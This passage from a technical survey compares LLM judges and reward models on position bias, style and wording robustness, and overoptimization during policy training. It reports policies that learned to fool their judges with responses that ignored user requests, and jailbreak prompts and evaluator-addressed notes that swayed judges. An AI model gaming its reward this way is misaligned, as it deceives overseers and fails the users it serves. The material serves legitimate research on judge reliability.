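| Pairwise, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Pointwise, before training | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
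| Pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

On PPE's correctness questions, adding the second order to the training data barely changed the flip rate (36.8% against 36.7%). Each correct verdict still earned its own point, so the judge could do well by guessing the same slot in both orders on hard pairs. The consistency reward, which gives a point only if the judge is right in both orders, cut flips to 28.7%, but accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58% with every kind of training.

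Whitehouse and colleagues correctly conclude that the pointwise judge is better by the strict measure, but that measure treats the two formats differently. When a verdict flips, one of the two verdicts was right. Giving half credit for each flip or tie compares the formats on equal terms, and neither is then clearly more accurate. The pointwise judge scores 58.5% on PPE, against 58.3% for the best pairwise judge, and leads by 61.7% to 58.5% on JudgeBench. At 70 billion parameters, the pairwise judge leads on both benchmarks, by about 1 and 2 points.

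Pointwise and pairwise judges fail in different ways. Subtracting the two PPE columns from 100% gives the share of pairs that a judge consistently gets wrong, which is 36.8% for the pointwise judge and 27.4% for the best pairwise one. If a developer runs the pairwise judge in both orders and treats a flip as a tie, the flipped pairs contribute nothing to the policy's update, whereas a consistent error pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The pointwise judge's greater consistency is therefore worth less than it seems, although that judge also needs fewer runs.

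A judge that flips less often can still be inaccurate. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge built on Llama 8B and trained on the same data, flipped on 25.7% of PPE pairs, fewer than any of the pairwise judges in the table. Its accuracy was about 53%, close to guessing.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved consistency without training on swapped pairs. Their method, DeCert, samples eight written judgments for each pair of answers and grades their reasoning. It checks whether the answers support the judgment's claims, whether the reasoning covers the important differences, and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. The judge then learns to prefer judgments with right verdicts to those with wrong ones. If all the sampled verdicts are right, it learns to prefer the best-argued judgment to the worst-argued.

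The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders was up to 14.8 points higher than before judge training, but that gain includes whatever ordinary training would have achieved. Compared with judges that Sun and colleagues trained on the same data using only the correctness of the verdict, the gain on JudgeBench was 3.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Qwen3-8B. Some of that may be due to higher accuracy, since a judge that is right more often will also be right in both orders more often. The result suggests that checking a judge's arguments makes its verdicts depend slightly less on order, perhaps because a verdict based on position is hard to justify from the text.

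### Changes in wording and format

Changing the order of the answers doesn't affect a scalar reward model's scores, but changing the text can. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 changes to RewardBench items, from typing errors and paraphrases to added comments in code. Each change is supposed to preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking of the answers. For example, an answer surrounded by stray quotation marks may deserve a lower score, but if both answers have them, the better one should still score higher.

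The tests covered seven reward models with classifier heads and three generative judges that choose a response by the probability of a verdict token. All ten are decoders. The table shows average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the changes. The last two columns are for a closely matched pair, a scalar reward model and a generative judge. Skywork built both on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change | Seven classifiers | Three generative judges | Skywork classifier | Skywork generative judge |
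|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors from neighboring keys | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Answer formats exchanged in mathematics | 10 | 12 | 23 | 15 |
| Text to be disregarded added above the prompt | 20 | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Prompt encoded with a simple letter shift | 27 | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| Code that never runs added to each program | 55 | 34 | 78 | 35 |
| Misleading comments in the code | 61 | 56 | 71 | 76 |

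The generative judges lose less on average in five of the six rows. But two of the three have 70 billion parameters, while the classifiers have between 3 and 27 billion. The two Skywork models have the same size and backbone, and the generative one loses less under four of the changes and more under two. It also takes both answers as input at once, and the two models may have had different training data. The results are therefore only weak evidence that using a verdict token helps, and they don't show whether written reasoning does.

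Judges of the same type differ from each other far more than the two averages do. The letter shift lowered one classifier's score by 5 points and another's by 64. Wu and colleagues also found that the classifier with the best original score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so a ranking on the unmodified benchmark is a poor guide to robustness.

The mathematics row shows that a high benchmark score can come partly from a preference for incidental formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics items, correct answers always put the result in a typeset box, while wrong answers always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats leaves the mathematical results unchanged, yet it lowered the Skywork classifier's accuracy from 95% to 73%.

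Part of the drop on paraphrased text may be legitimate. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so some of them probably changed the meaning. Another test, which translated items into Spanish and back five times, carries the same risk. It lowered accuracy by 15 points for the Skywork classifier and by 13 for Skywork's 70-billion-parameter generative judge. This explanation doesn't apply to the drops from exchanged formats or unused code.

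A change to the input can also alter the scores without altering the ranking. If it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, GRPO subtracts the shift out. But a policy's responses differ in wording, and if the judge scores two equivalent phrasings differently, training will reinforce one over the other even though neither is better.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by training a reward model to give paraphrases the same score. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss is

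loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

If the response scores 3.0 and its paraphrase 2.6, the second term is 10 × 0.16, or 1.6. Missing the human rating by almost 1.3 points would add the same amount to the loss, so training strongly pushes the model to score the two phrasings alike. The table compares this model with one trained on the same ratings without the second term.

| RewardBench domain | Original items: standard | Original items: with paraphrases | Changed items: standard | Changed items: with paraphrases |
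|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

In hard chat, the drop in score from original to changed items shrinks from 16.6 to 8.7 points, which Wu and colleagues describe as cutting it roughly in half. However, 4.2 points of that reduction come from a lower score on the original items, and only 3.6 points come from a higher score on the changed items. In safety, the model does worse on both kinds of items, possibly because the training data contained no safety examples.

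Besides paraphrases, the model also became more robust to typing errors, odd formatting and irrelevant text, none of which appeared in its training. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same ratings helped less, with a drop of 12.9 points in hard chat.

The more robust model was also better at choosing among responses. Wu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses, and a language model preferred the more robust model's choice in up to 59% of comparisons. The advantage remained when they compared only responses of nearly equal length.

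### When the worse answer is more polished

RM-Bench tests style more systematically. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and each wrong answer in three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three, the correct answer is more elaborate, in three the styles match, and in three the wrong answer is more elaborate. The table shows accuracy in percent for some leading reward models of 2024.

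| Judge | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork's judge had the best overall average, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more polished, scoring 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A policy trained on those comparisons would mostly learn to write more elaborately.

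Style can affect merit, because the concise versions are summaries and may leave out steps of a mathematical solution that a reader wants. That could justify a lower score for a concise correct answer, but it hardly justifies preferring a wrong answer.

SOLAR has the opposite bias. It favors plain answers, so it does best when the wrong answer is more elaborate. Tulu-2-DPO favors elaborate answers, even though both are chat models used as implicit reward models and their scores come from the same formula. As with position bias, training determines the direction of a bias that the design allows.

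Scoring each quality separately hasn't solved the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity, which should in principle keep length out of the correctness score. Liu and colleagues found that the correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

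### Comparing types of judge on style

Liu and colleagues made one direct comparison between types of reward model in RM-Bench, using linear-head and implicit models trained on the same four preference datasets, all from the Tulu family. The implicit models had the higher average accuracy for every training dataset, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This fits Razin and colleagues' earlier finding that implicit models do relatively well in mathematics and code after chat training, since those subjects make up half of the RM-Bench average. But the comparison isn't evidence about style, because it doesn't report separate results for the pairs with a polished wrong answer.

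Without the original model's log-probability, which an implicit reward normally subtracts, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, ending below the linear head on all four datasets. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a correct answer has a log-probability of −40 after training and −42 before, while a wrong but fluent answer has −35 after training and −34 before. The wrong answer has the higher raw value (−35 versus −40), but the correct answer scores higher after subtraction (+2 versus −1). Raw log-probability rewards text that is easy for the model to predict, such as fluent text, and subtracting the original model's value removes most of that advantage.

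Generative judges can have a similar weakness, even though they don't score a response by its probability. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found these judges tend to prefer responses to which they assign a higher probability.

It is hard to tell whether written reasoning makes a judge less easily swayed by style. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge of Whitehouse and colleagues scored 73.4% on RM-Bench, against 70.1% for Skywork's linear head on a backbone of the same size and family. However, Whitehouse and colleagues say their version of the benchmark has 4,000 samples. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, so all nine style combinations would give almost 12,000 comparisons, and three would give 3,981. If they used only pairs in matching styles, Skywork's comparable score is 74.7%, which is higher than the reasoning judge's. For single-pass decision models, the audit of Jev found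 that misleading style can make even a well-calibrated judge overconfident.

Length is the style feature that researchers have studied the longest. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%, or 2 cases in 23. All three judges were generative, so the difference must come from something else, such as ability or training. The problem persists in newer judges. Mittal and colleagues found that judges favored longer explanations in chats about code, while developers favored shorter ones.

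### Text that misleads a judge

Some text can make a judge favor a response without improving the answer. Some generative judges even accept responses with no content. The misleading comments in the *reWordBench* table are a milder case. The seven classifiers averaged 27% accuracy on those items and the three generative judges averaged 42%, so both types of judge tested chose the wrong program more often than the right one.

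Results were less uniform when Wu and colleagues tested whether prompts designed to defeat a chat model's safety training would make a judge prefer a harmful answer to a refusal. With one such prompt, Meta's Self-taught Evaluator, a generative judge with 70 billion parameters, fell from 91% accuracy to 8%. Skywork's generative judge, which is the same size and also built on Llama 3.1, fell from 92% to 89%. Among the classifiers, the change in accuracy ranged from an 8-point gain to a 55-point drop. Notes addressed to the evaluator had similarly uneven effects on the decision models in Subramanian's audit. A developer can't tell from a judge's type whether it will resist this kind of text and has to test the particular model.

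Retraining helps somewhat. The model trained on paraphrases also became more resistant to irrelevant text placed above the prompt, although it had never seen such text in training. A heavier penalty for inconsistent scores made it more resistant still. These tests use changes that people wrote in advance, without adapting them to the judge. Wu and colleagues expect changes optimized against a particular model to do more damage.

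### What the format rules out

A judge's format can exclude certain failures completely, and only those that depend on the arrangement of its input.

| What changes | Linear head, one answer | Score chosen from a rubric, one answer | Verdict on two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | no effect | no effect | possible, but averaging both orders cancels it |
| Order of score options | no options to reorder | possible | only if the prompt lists options |
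| Wording, length or formatting | possible | possible | possible |

A judge's format can at most make the failures in the last row more or less likely. It can't rule them out, because any judge has to respond to the text to judge it. Implicit reward models are more exposed to rewording because of their token-by-token output, and to fluency if the original model isn't available for comparison. Linear heads and verdict tokens each vary too much within their type for the averages to be very informative.

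Encoder judges have the least evidence. The smallest judge in RM-Bench has 2 billion parameters and the smallest in *reWordBench* has 3 billion, while most encoder judges have well under 1 billion. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) ran the *reWordBench* tests on Bradley-Terry and pairwise reward models that share a backbone, which separates the effect of input format from that of pretraining. But the backbones it names, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, are decoders.

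Mittal and colleagues included one encoder judge, PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters and builds on DeBERTa. It agreed with developers' choices between 47.0% and 51.8% of the time, no better than guessing. They report no order effect for it because they consider its scoring inherently independent of order. But PairRM compares two answers, and bidirectional attention doesn't guarantee that independence, so a measurement would be more convincing.

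None of these studies gave an encoder and a decoder with matched training the same pairs in both orders, or the same answers in different styles. Doing so would take little work, since swapping or rewording the answers given to PairRM or TinyRM requires no new labels.

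## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge

A benchmark measures how often a judge is right about responses collected in advance. In training, the responses come from a policy that changes to earn higher scores, so responses that the judge overrates become more common. Suppose a judge badly overrates one response in a thousand. That would lower its benchmark accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of including at least one such response, and choosing the highest-scoring response would select it. Reinforcement learning would also make similar responses more likely with each update.

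### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this pressure affects true quality. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on that model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimized a policy against each judge, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses.

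The results depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they separate. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality is

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises and β how fast the judge's errors cancel the gain. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can calculate the whole curve. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain is 0.83 for the best of 10 responses, 1.00 for the best of 150, 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The judge's own score for the chosen response keeps rising as n grows.

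With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for judges of all sizes, so a larger judge helps because its β is smaller. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't overoptimize more. A penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early.

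The decline in quality suggests that the judge consistently overrates some features and that the policy learns to produce them. Ordinary noise in the judge's scores can't explain it. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality, or half a point if the variances are equal. This ratio is never negative, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but wouldn't fall.

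### Later evidence, and other designs

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the largest possible gain is

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that moves further than about log(pM) can't gain anything more from the data and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. If the gain grows with the square root of log M, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 25%.

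This form fitted experiments on Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with R² values of 97% to 99%. Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting the policy's responses, not by gradient training. Their bound holds however a judge learns from the comparisons, so no architecture can beat it within their theoretical model. But that model assumes the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A pretrained backbone also provides such information, and architectures may differ in how well they use it.

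All the judges in both studies are decoders with a scalar head, but overoptimization can occur without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the GPT-4-judged win rates of policies trained with these methods, and correcting the objective for length didn't stop the win rates from declining.

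*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for encoders. It used online DPO, in which a judge labels pairs of the policy's current responses and the policy trains on those labels. One judge was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, the small encoder that did poorly on reasoning in Pan's comparison. Another was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork decoder with a scalar head. For the runs that chose pairs at random, the table shows the change in the policies' average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three runs.

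| Policy | DeBERTa, harmlessness | Skywork, harmlessness | DeBERTa, instructions | Skywork, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 ± 16.0 | +0.2 ± 0.1 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −10.4 ± 17.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.3 ± 1.5 | +1.2 ± 0.1 | +0.9 ± 0.5 | −9.4 ± 15.8 |
| Gemma-2B | −12.4 ± 14.1 | +0.3 ± 0.6 | +1.2 ± 0.7 | −9.6 ± 17.1 |

On harmlessness, the encoder seems to be the weak judge, as Oh and colleagues intended. When DeBERTa judged the comparisons, Qwen3 won 98% of them against its starting version, but it lost 5 points of general ability. On instruction following, the stronger decoder caused the damage instead. Probably no single run matched the averages in the last column. If one run in three loses about 30 points and the other two lose nothing, the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 17, almost exactly as in the table. Three runs are too few to say which judge causes such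 collapses more often, and the two judges also differ in size and training data.

A policy can collapse completely while its win rate under the judge stays high. In a Gemma run against Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter safety reward model, the average response in a small sample shrank from 206 characters to none by step 500, yet the policy's win rate was still above 70%. Preferring an empty response isn't absurd if harmlessness is the only criterion, but the policy had become useless. Policies trained on harmlessness labels from GPT-5-mini kept their general ability on average, though the paper lists a learning rate five times lower for its GPT-5 runs, which may have helped.

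Ning and colleagues' PPO runs with ESFP-RM don't settle the question for encoders either, since that judge relies on a decoder's explanations.

### One policy, four rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the best-controlled comparison of two readouts during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 5,584 mathematics problems and changed only the reward. The first run used their decision model, and the second used the verdict-token probabilities of the same 27-billion-parameter backbone, prompted and calibrated in the same way. The third used the answer key. The fourth used a coin flip, because earlier research found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 256 responses per step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on two years of the AIME, a harder competition.

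| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens per MATH500 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 837 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 863 |
| Verdict-token probability | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 856 |
| Decision model | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 1,049 |

The policy trained against the decision model beat the policy trained on random rewards by 4.0 points on MATH500 (95% interval 2.05 to 6.05), so the reward itself caused most of the gain. It scored about the same as the policy trained on the answer key (interval for the difference −1.75 to 1.50), even though the decision model never saw the reference answers. Training on the answer key lengthened responses by the same amount, so the longer responses aren't a sign that the policy exploited the judge.

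The study doesn't show that the decision readout trains a better policy than ordinary verdict probabilities. The decision-readout policy led by 1.3 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 3.1. Halfway through training, the verdict-token policy was ahead, at 74.8% to 73.9%, but a second evaluation of the same decision-model checkpoint gave 74.9%, so noise in the evaluation can change the order. The AIME sets have 30 problems each, too few to separate the two policies.

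The two rewards did differ in quality on the policy's own responses. Each row covers the 25,600 responses from one run, which Agnihotri and Kapoor checked against the answer key.

| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average reward minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Verdict-token probability | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

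The decision model's ECE is about half the other judge's, and its calibration held up on a policy that contributed nothing to the calibration data. But much of this advantage may not have affected the policy's training. The last column shows that both judges gave too little reward on average, and this shortfall accounts for most of each ECE. GRPO cancels any shortfall shared by all the responses to a prompt. A shortfall that affects only correct answers makes the updates smaller but does not change their direction. How well a judge ranks responses matters more, and the two judges perform similarly on ranking.

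In 57% of groups, the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong, so neither reward gave it much to learn from. The decision model's better ranking could help only in the other groups. When exactly one of the eight answers was correct, the decision model gave it the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the verdict token.

### Where the probabilities stopped being right

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained the policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The decision model, which had been underconfident before, was now overconfident. Its average probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct.

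A change in the base rate would explain both errors. The calibration data contained 36% correct answers. Suppose a correct answer is four times as likely as an incorrect one to have a particular text. The probability that a response with that text is correct should then be 0.69 if 36% of all answers are correct, 0.45 if 17% are, and 0.90 if 70% are. A judge that always returns 0.69 gives too high a probability on hard problems and too low a probability on easy ones, even though it evaluates the response equally well in both cases. The decision model still ranked the hard answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers but haven't tested this.

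On these problems, the reward also included partial credit. A second question asked the decision model for the first wrong step, and the reward became

reward = P(correct) + (1 − P(correct)) × 0.5 × progress,

where progress is the expected share of steps before the first error. The resulting policy reached 74.1% on MATH500. The answer key alone gave 75.3%, and the answer key plus partial credit for wrong answers gave 75.7%, though the differences between these three policies are within the noise.

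Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than under the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. Much of the 0.41 is partial credit, though Agnihotri and Kapoor blame overconfidence. If the judge gives a wrong answer a 0.2 probability of being correct, and half the steps were completed before the error, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.4. Partial credit can't be the whole problem, since it did no visible harm when added to the answer key.

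The decision model seems to assign credit to the right steps. When the policy restarted just before the step the decision model had flagged, it solved the problem 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after. For randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. On ProcessBench, where people marked the first error, the decision model scored 0.772, compared with 0.722 for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on individual steps and 0.682 for the verdict token.

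### Readout, extra training and the scalar alternative

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a control that helps separate the effect of the readout from that of the decision model's extra training. They fitted a new head to the plain backbone's hidden states, using 1,600 labelled answers from PPE. This improved the backbone's Brier score from 0.217 to 0.198, while a new head on the decision model's hidden states scored 0.177. A trained head therefore closes about half of the gap between the two models, and the rest comes from how decision training changed the underlying network.

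They also compared the judges offline with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They calibrated every judge on the same 100 labels. The table shows accuracy in percent, followed by the Brier score. Brier scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Decision model | Verdict token | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, one answer at a time | 73.5 / 0.184 | 65.8 / 0.222 | 66.8 / 0.217 |
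| JudgeBench | 78.0 / 0.297 | 70.8 / 0.373 | 74.4 / 0.352 |
| RM-Bench | 89.1 / 0.160 | 84.8 / 0.219 | 95.1 / 0.079 |
| RewardBench 2 | 85.2 / 0.214 | 84.7 / 0.215 | 89.4 / 0.153 |

The decision model is better at telling whether an answer is correct, and the scalar model is better on two benchmarks that resemble its training data. Within PPE, the scalar model did better on code and graduate-level science. The decision model's confidence was least reliable on code, where only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 were correct. Without calibration, the sigmoid of the scalar score averaged 0.90 on a set of answers of which 47% were correct, which is expected because the score has no fixed zero.

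Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't train a policy against the scalar model, so its mixed results here are weak evidence of how it would perform as a reward. The training results come from a single run per reward, with one small policy and one subject. The judge is about 16 times the size of the policy. FuturixAI, which developed the judge, also conducted the study. The policy showed no sign of exploiting the decision model, but 25,600 responses is a short test.

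### Reasoning judges as rewards

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on general requests that have no answer key. Their standard of quality was the 0-to-9 score given to each response by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores, some with written reasoning and some without. They trained the main reasoning judges first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

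Each judge then supplied the GRPO reward for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, agreement measures how closely the judge matches gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last column shows how the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement | Scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
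| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | mixed |
| 4B, imitated reasoning, long | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | kept rising |

Agreement on the test set barely predicted these outcomes. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still failed, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had one of the lowest and appeared to succeed. Every policy eventually received close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

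The apparent success also came from exploiting the judge. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the best-scoring policy. The responses consistently failed to do what the user had asked but still led the judge to rate them highly. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this pattern didn't lower the scores it gave. The responses also misled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. The policy, which started as Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and more than 4 points above Gemini 2.5.

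Judges with and without reasoning therefore both failed, but they differed in whether a second judge detected the failure. Imitation may explain this difference. A judge that learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably shares many of its weaknesses, so responses that fool one also fool the other. Judges that learned to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b had different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b could detect responses that exploited them. Imitation doesn't explain why longer reasoning helped, though longer traces may copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning more fully.

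The pattern took a long time to appear. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By then each policy had produced at least 700,000 responses, more than 25 times as many as in a run by Agnihotri and Kapoor. Their decision model might have held up for that long too, but nobody has tested it. Their answer-key check would at least have revealed a failure, but general requests have no answer key.

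### Why benchmark accuracy predicts training results poorly

A judge can also score well on a benchmark but produce a poor policy, even when the policy doesn't exploit it. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to label responses for DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. A Skywork scalar model scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, while Qwen3-235B, a chat model returning the mean of its score distribution, scored 74.4%. But in early experiments, policies trained on Skywork's labels were significantly worse, so Melikidze and colleagues chose the chat model. They give no figures for this comparison and don't explain the result, so it is useful mainly as a warning.

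Their main experiments show the same disconnect. They built several datasets from the same prompts and used each one to train both a policy and a reward model. The dataset that improved the policy most, by 13.7 points on average over four benchmarks, produced the worst reward model on RewardBench 2. Every pair in that dataset matched a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model. The policy learned a lot from that difference, but such uniform pairs prepared the reward model poorly for judging other responses. However, most of the policy's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where another language model is the judge.

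Training seems to help more when the quality gap between the two responses in a pair is larger. One selection method produced pairs with average scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5, and training on them raised the policy's average by 2.3 points. Another produced pairs with averages of 4.75 and 1.97, and the gain was 12.7 points.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for policy-gradient training. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, both the score and true quality improve slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. The reason is visible in the simplest case, a policy that stores one adjustable number per response and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for response y is

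π(y) × (r(y) − mean reward),

where π(y) is its probability. The length of the whole gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward, so a reward with little variance gives a weak push.

Suppose four equally likely responses have true qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. One judge ranks them correctly but scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A second judge swaps the middle two, scoring the responses 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The second judge would do worse on an accuracy benchmark because it ranks one of the six pairs wrongly, but a small training step with it raises average true quality about 17 times as much as one with the first judge.

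Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, changes this. In the same example, the perfect ranking then improves quality about 1.4 times as fast as the flawed one. The variance result therefore matters most for training that keeps the reward's scale, such as the version of GRPO that Agnihotri and Kapoor used. Even with the division, exact ties provide no training signal, and written reasoning can create them. When Melikidze and colleagues let Qwen3-235B reason first, in 88.4% of comparisons it put all its probability on a single score for every quality it rated. With reasoning, 11.3% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with none without it.

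Reward variance also depends on the policy. A judge may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, so the best judge for one starting policy may not be the best for another. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses cannot measure this dependence.

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues address the further problem that a generative judge may rank responses better than a scalar judge without supplying a much better reward. Their generative judge scored clearly higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench than a scalar judge with the same backbone and preference data, but most of the advantage disappeared when each supplied a reward. They blame the use of a verdict's probability as a score, since learning to compare responses doesn't require a judge's confidence to reflect how much better one response is.

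RRC still uses comparisons, but not probabilities. The judge compares the policy's responses to a prompt with each other, and each response earns a point for every win. Repeated votes reduce noise, and a correction step removes circular verdicts by overruling the ones with the least support. To save compute, another version compares each response with a few reference responses instead. Compared with rewards based on probabilities, RRC raised the policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard-V2. Language models judge both benchmarks, but the score on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test with fixed answers, also rose from 52.9% to 57.3%, so the gains aren't limited to scores from judge models.

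In a complete ranking, the number of wins reflects only the order of the responses, although Wang and colleagues argue that it also reflects how much better one is than another. Four responses without ties or cycles always earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, whether they are nearly identical or far apart, and GRPO always turns these into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Fixing the variance in advance guarantees a signal but gives full weight to trivial differences. Comparing with reference responses partly avoids this problem, because two similar responses will often beat the same references and tie.

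Ranking doesn't protect against exploitation either. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on each response's share of wins within its group, which is the same reward up to a constant factor. With a judge that didn't reason, gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the policy collapsed as before. With a reasoning judge, the policy reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, close to OpenAI's o3, again with responses that misled the judge. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores.

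## What training pipelines use as judges, and what happens when judge and policy are related

Developers of large models choose a judge to get a good model, whereas researchers in the policy-training experiments chose judges to make a comparison. The developers' technical reports describe the judge they used, but they rarely publish runs with a different one, so the reports are better evidence about practice than about reliability.

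### From preference models to policies that judge themselves

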